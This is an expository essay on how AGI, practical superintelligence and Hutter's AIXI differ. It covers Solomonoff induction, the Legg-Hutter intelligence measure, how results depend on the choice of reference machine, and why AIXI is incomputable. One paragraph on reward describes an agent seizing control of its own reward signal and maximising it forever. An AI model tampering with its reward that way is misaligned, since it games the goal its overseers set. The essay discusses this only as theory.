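# Theoretical superintelligence, realisable AGI, and the missing definition of AGI

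## Three ideas that share the words "general" and "super"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though people dispute exactly where the threshold lies. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level, but the word has two uses that readers easily confuse. In mathematical work, it can refer to the most intelligent agent that could exist if computation were unlimited. Companies and lawmakers use it for a machine that somebody might build with finite chips and electricity.

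The two terms cover three ideas, all of which appear in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Universal AI is the theory of the best possible agent under unlimited computation. Its central model is AIXI, an agent defined mathematically by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the paper. Practical superintelligence, or ASI, is a finite system that would outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AGI, as the paper uses the term, is a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* puts the three on a single scale of intelligence, with universal AI at the far end. More computing power and better methods might carry an AGI up to practical superintelligence, but they could not carry it to the far end, because no machine of any size could run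 AIXI. Real systems can only approximate it.

### Where the words came from

Decades before "superintelligence" became a common term, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and expected it to be the last invention people would need to make. His argument requires less than his definition, since a machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but was bad at poetry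 could start the same process.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, that new ways of manufacturing could set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to stop. Until then, people had limited the pace of weapons production, because they tire, make mistakes, stop work at night and sometimes refuse to fight. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for AI systems that would remove this limit. They would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. His argument depended on whether they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, not on whether they were conscious. He also expected that real systems would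 resemble people only roughly and would develop in unexpected forms, without stopping at human equivalence.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and a few years later other people arrived at it without knowing of his paper. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" was too controversial. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel felt that term insulted everyone else's work as weak, including Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind,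 suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less.

The editors wanted a name for a research programme. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. They thought such programs made up the vast bulk of the field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a similar account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, saying that researchers who thought the field had become too focused on single tasks adopted the term to recover the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told the magazine that the term was also "a pejorative", used to separate researchers doing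 meaningful work from those wasting their time on games. Bryson pointed out that some of the supposedly narrow work later helped the whole field advance.

Goertzel and Pennachin's volume (copyright 2007) also has a chapter by Hutter on "universal algorithmic intelligence", the theory behind AIXI. It appears alongside chapters about systems that their designers meant to build. The book that gave AGI its name thus put an ideal that no computer can run and a practical engineering goal under the same title.

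The philosopher Nick Bostrom needed a word for a forecast. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. By "superintelligence" he meant an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, and he counted wisdom, social skill and creativity in science among the fields it would have to lead. The definition leaves open what the thing consists of and whether it has experiences. It shuts out companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. (Nobody, as Bostrom remarked, can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

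The brain is a convenient yardstick for forecasters because they can try to count its operations. Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the firing rate and the information in each signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower estimate, 10^14, by scaling up from the retina. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. If processor speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. These dates are only for hardware, and Bostrom treated software as a separate problem. Genewein and colleagues have since changed the comparison from the best single brain to large groups of experts, so even the practical sense of "superintelligence" has no fixed threshold.

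### Agents, environments and rewards

Defining a most intelligent agent exactly requires a description of intelligence that does not depend on brains. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from a survey of psychologists' definitions and condensed them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything it deals with. At each turn, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is.

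The reward allows the same agent to be given different goals. If a designer built in a single goal, the agent could only pursue that one. Explaining each new goal in words would assume that the agent understands language, which even a dog doesn't. With a reward signal, the agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. People train animals in the same way.

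Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they land the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round. If instead each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads have probability p² and exactly one head has probability 2p(1 − p), so guessing 2 becomes the better policy once p exceeds 2/3. The player doesn't know p, but a good agent notices the surplus of heads after some rounds and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence to give credit for this kind of learning.

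This framework does not depend on how the agent works inside, so it applies equally to a person, a chess program and a mathematical function that no physical device could compute, such as AIXI.

### What programs can and cannot do

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing gave this idea a precise form, now known as a Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state of the machine and symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it reaches a halting state. With the right table and enough time, a Turing machine can do anything an ordinary computer can do. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they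 can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and imitate it.

A question is computable if some program always halts with the right answer to it. Genewein and colleagues adopt the widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If it is right, the class of all computable environments includes every environment an agent could meet in the real world, which is why theorists of universal AI chose that class.

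Some questions are incomputable, meaning that no program always halts with the right answer, however long it is allowed to run. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a century may still stop later.

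Turing's argument, in its modern form, starts by supposing that there were a program H that always halted and correctly output "halts" or "runs for ever" for every program and input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would halt if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. H is wrong in this case whichever answer it gives, so no such program can exist.

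People can still work out whether many particular programs halt. The proof rules out only a single method that works for every program. Such a method would settle Goldbach's conjecture without any number theory. One could write a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stops if it finds one, then use the method to determine whether the program halts. AIXI runs into this problem because its planning draws on all computable environments at once, and so on programs that may never finish.

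Calling a problem incomputable is a much stronger claim than saying it needs a lot of compute, the number of elementary operations that a system uses in training or running. Perfect chess is computable. The rules make every game finite, so a program could in principle follow every line of play to its end and pick the best move, but this would need so much compute that it would take absurdly long.

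Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, and that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They call the estimate rough, and the trend may not last. Growth on that scale can make some tasks feasible that require far too much computation today, but it cannot make the halting problem solvable, because the proof holds however fast H runs and however much memory it has.

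### Breadth and level

Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, with performance, how well it handles them. A pocket calculator, an example from Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

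| System | Range of tasks | Level of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any person |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | One board game | Above the best human players |
| First large language models | Almost anything expressible in text | Weak |
| AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly the median person |
| Practical superintelligence | Virtually all human activities | Above large groups of experts |
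| AIXI | All computable environments | The highest possible on average |

People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they define it differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford focused on breadth when they argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, since the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many others now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Goertzel considers the human level an arbitrary point on the way up, and the early AGI researchers fully expected machines to pass it.

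Goertzel conceded that "general" was a weak point of the name "AGI", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because cognitive abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but for related reasons they plan badly. Such trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that any finite mind could be best at everything. One system can still handle a wider range of problems than another, which is all that the column for range requires. But the trade-offs make it hard to say how wide that range must be for a system to count as "general", and which failures it may still have.

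AIXI needs no threshold for how general or capable it must be, because its aim is the highest expected reward across every computable environment. Both the aim and the range of environments have exact mathematical definitions, but nobody can build AIXI. For the systems that companies do build, IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* records no agreed test of whether one is an AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

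## Superintelligence defined by unlimited computation: AIXI

Unlimited computation would be enough to play perfect chess, because the rules fix what each move leads to. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists problems that would still look hard, including driving a car, predicting the stock market and babysitting a nephew. An agent cannot search through the consequences of its actions if it doesn't know what they are. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for how an agent with unlimited computation should act when it starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It plans by exhaustive search and learns by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

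### Solomonoff induction

Someone taking an intelligence test will normally continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. *Universal Intelligence* uses this example to show that past data alone never determine a prediction. People answer 10 because "add 2" is the simpler rule. This preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is called Occam's razor.

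Solomonoff made the razor exact by treating every program as a hypothesis. First choose a universal Turing machine U, which will serve as the reference machine, the computer on which program lengths count. Then feed it random bits, tossing a fair coin for each one. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), which is one in eight for a 3-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit program. Solomonoff's probability for a string of data x is the total chance that the machine's output begins with x:

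M(x) = Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output on U begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

To predict the next bit, one compares the weight of the programs that continue x with a 1 to the weight of those that continue it with a 0. Suppose that only two programs still fit the data, a 10-bit program that predicts 1 and a 14-bit program that predicts 0. The shorter one has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 16/17, or about 94%. If the next bit is 0, the shorter program no longer fits, and only the longer one is used for later predictions. The real sum always includes infinitely many programs that fit, but the rule is the same. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces the idea of keeping every hypothesis that fits to Epicurus, the preference for simple ones to Ockham, and the use of a weighted mixture to Bayes.

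The quality of the predictions depends on the simplicity of the data, which Kolmogorov complexity measures. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero in a loop. A long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. K is incomputable, so Solomonoff's method defines ideal prediction, but no computer can run it exactly.

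*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) derives a limit on the method's total prediction error. The error at each step is the square of 1 minus the probability that the method gave to the bit that came next. If some program generates the sequence, these errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 × K, or about 0.35 K, over infinitely many steps, where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the total is at most 35. Each step at which the method gave the true bit a probability below one half adds more than a quarter to the total, so there can be at most 138 such steps. A similar bound holds for random processes with computable probabilities, and the method's predictions then converge to the true probabilities.

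The choice of reference machine matters little here. Any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them. Changing machines therefore changes K by no more than the length of the interpreter, for any string. A predictor based on a poorly chosen machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes, then predicts as well as any other.

### From prediction to action

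Solomonoff's predictor only watches. To turn it into an agent, Hutter let the programs play the part of the environment. Each program q reads the agent's actions and outputs an observation and a reward after each one. At turn t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here, a stands for an action and e for a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The subscripts number the turns, and m is the last turn the agent considers, its horizon. The line is easiest to read from the right, starting with the final sum. This sum covers only programs q that output exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ on the reference machine when they receive the actions a₁ to aₘ. Everything before turn t has already happened, so a program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing. AIXI learns by eliminating such programs.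 The remaining programs together determine the weight of one possible future, and the square bracket contains the total reward in that future.

The rest of the line works backwards from the horizon. Σ(eₘ) adds up the weighted rewards over every percept that might follow the last action, and max(aₘ) gives the largest value of this sum over the possible last actions. The same two steps repeat for each earlier turn, back to the present. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can depend on what it sees. At the far left, "arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum, rather than the maximum itself. If two actions tie, either will do.

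A playground slide, another example from *Universal Intelligence*, shows why an agent needs to look ahead. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. From the top it always slides down, which gives sixteen times the reward that resting would give in the same turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead never chooses to climb, but one that looks two turns ahead does.

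How far ahead an agent should look, its horizon, has no single right answer. Suppose that a cautious agent settles almost at once for a steady 0.9 per turn, whereas a more curious one averages only 0.2 over its first 80 turns of exploration but earns 1 on every turn after that. After 100 turns the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. The choice of reference machine also matters significantly, as Hutter later helped to prove. He had originally thought it mattered only slightly and considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI.

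More recent papers usually write AIXI in a shorter form. They give each environment ν in the class of computable environments a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are AIXI's prior, meaning its beliefs before it has any evidence. The weighted sum of all the environments is the universal mixture, ξ, and AIXI is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected reward in ξ.

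### The Legg-Hutter measure

The same weights can serve to grade any agent, and this gives the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ runs over all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit of that length halves the environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments.

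A complex environment can still be easy. If it gives full reward whatever the agent does, an agent that never moves does as well as any other. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by complexity anyway because they wanted to reward agents for applying Occam's razor correctly, and the razor concerns how simple a hypothesis is, not how hard the task is.

The measure ranks simple agents roughly as expected. A random agent scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. *Universal Intelligence* compares it with a basic learner that records which action has earned the best rewards after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and experiments the other 10%. The basic learner beats the random agent in almost every environment. It also outscores Deep Blue, which is superb at chess, a fairly complex environment, but useless elsewhere. Deep Blue would need reprogramming if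 the rules of chess changed, whereas Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player. How people would score is unknown, but Legg and Hutter suspected that they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human senses.

Hutter preferred a graded measure of intelligence because any threshold between "intelligent" and "not intelligent" would be arbitrary. But a graded measure alone cannot define AGI, because that definition needs a threshold somewhere in the middle of the scale.

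### What AIXI is best at

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. Genewein and colleagues explain that this means no agent can expect more reward on average over all computable environments when simpler ones count for more in the way described. Other agents may do better in a particular environment.

An example from Hutter shows why no agent could be best in every environment. In one environment, choosing action 1 on the first turn leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 every turn for ever, and choosing action 0 leads to hell, with a reward of 0 for ever. In a second environment, the actions are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must still choose, and either action is catastrophic in one of the two. A predictor doesn't face this problem, because a wrong guess about the next bit doesn't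 change the bits that follow. Actions can be irreversible, so the error bounds for Solomonoff's method have no general counterpart for agents.

Legg and Hutter's measure rewards the choice most likely to succeed given what the agent could know, and AIXI is best only in that sense. Such a choice can still turn out worse than a stupid one. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will be answering yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer no and survive.

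### A different reference machine

Everything so far assumes one fixed reference machine. A toy version of the measure with three environments shows how much can depend on the choice of machine. A specialist earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in the other two, and a generalist earns 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | Bits on first machine | Weight | Bits on second machine | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
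|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 5 | 0.031 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 8 | 0.004 | 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.7 |

On the first machine, the specialist scores 1 × 0.125 = 0.125 and the generalist scores 0.7 × (0.125 + 0.031 + 0.004), or about 0.112, so the specialist counts as more intelligent. Environment A carries 78% of the total weight, so the generalist would have to earn more than 0.78 everywhere to overtake an agent that has mastered only A. On the second machine, A happens to need 5 bits and B only 3. The specialist's score falls to about 0.031 while the generalist's stays at 0.112, which reverses the ranking even though neither agent has changed. The generalist's score is unchanged only because it earns the same reward everywhere, and the heaven-and-hell example rules out an agent that earns a high reward in every environment.

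Legg and Hutter knew that changing the universal machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. However, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct universal machines on which AIXI behaves uselessly even though it follows its own equation exactly.

One of their constructions makes every action equally good. Suppose that the agent will live for m turns and has two possible actions. The new machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each turn. When the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. All keys have equal weight, so whichever action the agent chooses, under its prior the environment is equally likely to receive either one. Every policy therefore has the same expected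 reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is plainly contrived. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and an agent with a longer life would need a different machine.

The other construction, the "dogmatic prior", is more troubling. It starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and adds to the mixture an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. This environment has a hundred times the weight of the ordinary mixture. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If the agent deviates, it assigns a 99% probability to never receiving any reward again. With rewards scaled so that the best possible outcome is 1, deviating can be worth at most about 0.0099. AIXI will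 therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to be worth more than 0.01.

The policy can be arbitrarily bad, as long as it earns some reward. If it predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will copy it and be right a third of the time, whereas coin tosses would be right half the time. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can stay for ever at any machine that pays a little. AIXI explores whenever it expects to gain by finding out more, which Genewein and colleagues describe as automatically balancing exploration against known rewards. But the expected gain depends on AIXI's prior, and a dogmatic prior can rule out even one experiment.

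The choice of machine can also drastically change an agent's intelligence score. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can come arbitrarily close to the minimum score on another. The agent that gets the minimum score is one that seeks the least reward, which they call AIXI's twin sister. Reaching that minimum is as hard as reaching the maximum. They also prove that any computable policy comes arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine, so there is a machine on which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

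They also show that a weaker claim for AIXI, which seemed to avoid the problem, is trivial. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the reference machine, but in the class of all computable environments, so is every other agent. Suppose a second agent did at least as well as the first everywhere and better somewhere. The two must act differently at some point in some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first agent's action and 0 forever after any other. The second agent does worse in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. Even an agent that never does anything is therefore Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is no evidence that an agent performs well.

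Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Hutter invented AIXI, and the results are proofs, so there is little room to dispute them. The phrase "the most intelligent possible agent" is therefore incomplete without a specified reference machine.

### Bennett's computational dualism

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) attributes this result to a wider mistake. A program does nothing until something interprets it. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter that turns it into behaviour and f₃ the world in which that behaviour has effects, then success is a property of f₃(f₂(f₁)). The same software may behave quite differently under another interpreter, so Bennett argues that any claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone is subjective. He calls the mistake "computational dualism". Descartes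 held that an immaterial mind steered the body through the pineal gland, and Bennett thinks AI theorists repeat this error when they picture a software mind directing a hardware body.

Bennett's alternative treats the system as part of its environment and describes a task only by its inputs and the outputs that count as correct. It defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. Among the rules that fit the examples, Bennett prefers the "weakest", the one that leaves the most possibilities open, rather than the shortest, as Solomonoff does. Unlike length, weakness depends on what a rule allows rather than on the language used to write it. Bennett derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour from this. Physical systems cannot reach this bound either, because they have only a finite vocabulary for describing the world.

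The argument is sound for software alone, since a file that plays chess on one processor is noise on another. But it fits the Legg-Hutter measure less well, because the measure scores policies. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to every history, so it needs no interpreter to determine what it does. The choice of reference machine instead affects the weights on the environments and AIXI's own prior. Bennett's bound also needs weights. He gives every task the same probability, because he holds that anything else would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. That is a reasonable convention, but it is still an assumption about which tasks a system will meet, and a different assumption could change which policy is best.

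### Replies about the reference machine

It is hard to say in general which reference machines are natural, and so to rule out the one that produces the dogmatic prior. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's own complexity, for instance by allowing it few states and symbols. The physicist Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of universal machines, based on how easily they can imitate one another, that would single out the simplest. Leike and Hutter report that no such ranking exists. Another option is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. This test could also admit the dogmatic machine described above. By Leike and Hutter's figures, that machine needs an interpreter of only about seven bits to imitate an ordinary one, and if the dogma is as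 simple as "do nothing", the interpreter needed in the other direction is short too. Sensible people may well agree on a machine, but so far they have no theorem to show that the choice is right.

A more common reply is that the choice of machine cannot matter in the long run, because switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. Genewein and colleagues repeat this reply but concede that the choice may matter in practice. The reply is correct for prediction, for the reason given earlier. It fails for the Legg-Hutter score, because an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length. A 100-bit interpreter can change that weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30, and the toy example needed a change of only two bits. The reply also fails for AIXI's behaviour. A predictor sees every bit whether or not it guessed right, so the data eventually correct its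 prior. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it learns to predict those results accurately but may never find out what other actions would have led to.

This suggests making the agent explore more than AIXI would. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds a component for exploration, and on average over time its performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But this guarantee only compares the agent, at each moment, with the best that anyone could do from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap it can't escape, where all actions are equally bad, still meets the standard perfectly. BayesExp must also take actions that it can predict are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for general agents would be.

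As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues propose collecting as much data as possible from relevant sources and training an approximate predictor or agent on it, so that experience of the actual world replaces an arbitrary starting point. This is probably the most useful remedy for anyone who wants to build something, especially if the data record what happened when many different people tried many different things. It would not help an agent that learned only from its own obedience to a dogma. It also gives up the theory's universality, since a system trained on data from our world is an expert only on our world.

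### Whether all computable worlds are the right worlds

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds is not the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Almost all of those worlds are nothing like ours, and an agent could earn much of its score in environments nobody will ever encounter. Hutter had already pointed out that any agent whose beliefs about a given environment are closer to the truth than AIXI's will outperform AIXI there, and will probably do worse elsewhere.

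Narrowing the class of environments means assuming something about the world in advance, and that assumption might be false. With the class of all computable environments, an agent has to assume only that its world is computable. Leike and Hutter call this a rather weak assumption because the class is so large. It could still be false, but Legg and Hutter argue that nothing in standard physics is incomputable in the relevant sense. They include quantum theory, since quantum computers can be faster than ordinary ones but cannot compute anything new. Even if someone discovered an incomputable process, a computable approximation of the universe would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations. The class does exclude any environment that contains AIXI, because AIXI is itself incomputable. As a result, AIXI cannot consider itself part of the world.

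These replies defend the breadth of the class better than they defend the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which approaches the subject through decisions with missing data, welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to how well an agent decides in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend that appeal on the grounds that people generally consider it rational to prefer simple hypotheses, and that intelligence tests already reward this. That is a good reason to give simple environments more weight than complex ones, but it hardly shows that each extra bit should halve the weight, and it cannot show which machine to use for counting the bits. The measure makes most sense as a standard for an agent whose future environment is completely unknown. Engineers usually know a great deal about where their systems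 will work, so a high average over all computable environments is neither necessary nor sufficient for their purposes.

### Whether reward captures intelligence

The last objection is that AIXI's formula contains only reward, while people consider creativity, understanding and learning part of intelligence. Hutter argued that one can formulate most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence as the pursuit of some goal. On this view, an agent that earns reward in enough different environments must be able to learn, plan and recognise patterns, because some of those environments require it. Legg and Hutter granted that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having any goals, but argued that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

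Putting the reward in the environment also hides the problem that an agent could gain control of its own reward. The outside world doesn't supply rewards as numbers. In people, something inside the body interprets a hot stove as bad. A perfect agent with complete control over its own reward would give itself the maximum for ever, which *Universal Intelligence* compares to taking drugs. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they include it in the environment for convenience. This is harmless in a definition, where the mathematician decides what earns reward, but anyone who built such an agent would have to keep it from tampering with the mechanism that rewards it.

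The philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper doubt. He imagined a machine that can hold any conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. It would appear intelligent, yet it seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments has the ability they set out to define, however absurd its inner workings. Bennett disagrees because he cares about how efficiently a system learns, and even a table can make accurate predictions given enough examples. Legg and Hutter's measure does take some account of speed, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward in the meantime, but a table filled in beforehand avoids that loss because it has nothing left to learn.

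One side is defining a level of performance and the other a way of reaching it. Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table like Block's can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if it lists AIXI's actions for enough initial steps, because the rewards after that hardly count. Such a table exists for any given length, and an ordinary computer with enough memory could use it. But no program can fill in tables of every length, because that would amount to computing AIXI.

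## How far the ideal is from anything that can run

Several different obstacles prevent anyone from building AIXI, although people often describe them all as a need for infinite compute. No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly, however long it runs. Some programs produce guesses that eventually settle on nearly optimal actions, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. Others compute a weakened version of AIXI, but would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a single action. Physics also limits how much any machine can compute, and computing becomes unaffordable well before it reaches that limit.

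### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine, using an argument similar to Turing's. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, a programmer could use it to build an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward forever once it does anything else. This environment would be computable, so it would have a positive weight in AIXI's mixture.

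AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so as the zeros accumulate, the reward it expects from then on eventually falls below a millionth of the maximum. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has not fallen, and in that environment any other action earns the maximum. AIXI must therefore expect at least a millionth of the maximum from another action. The reward it expects from its best action would have to be both below a millionth of the maximum and at least that much, so no such program can exist.

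### Guesses that eventually settle

A quantity is limit computable if some program outputs an endless series of guesses that converges to it. The halting problem is limit computable. A guessing program first outputs "runs for ever", then simulates the given program and changes its guess to "halts" if the simulation stops. It changes its guess at most once, but until it does, there is no general way to tell whether it will. The harder problem of whether a program halts on every possible input is not limit computable.

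Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be at least limit computable. An ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything beyond that level, so an ideal beyond it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Going further would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts.

AIXI does not meet this standard by default, partly because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values can keep changing order forever, so the guess about which action to take never settles. Either action would be equally good, but establishing that two values are equal is harder than finding the larger of two different values.

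The other reason is that some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that go on for ever, and it is very hard to work out which futures do. It also leads to odd choices. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another earns 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. The original definition favours the second action. Leike and Hutter replace it with a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives, which favours the first.

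With the new definition, they prove that for every reference machine and any positive ε chosen in advance, there is a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is always within ε of the best possible. Ties between actions no longer matter, because the agent needs each action's value only to within ε/2. The margin can even shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate.

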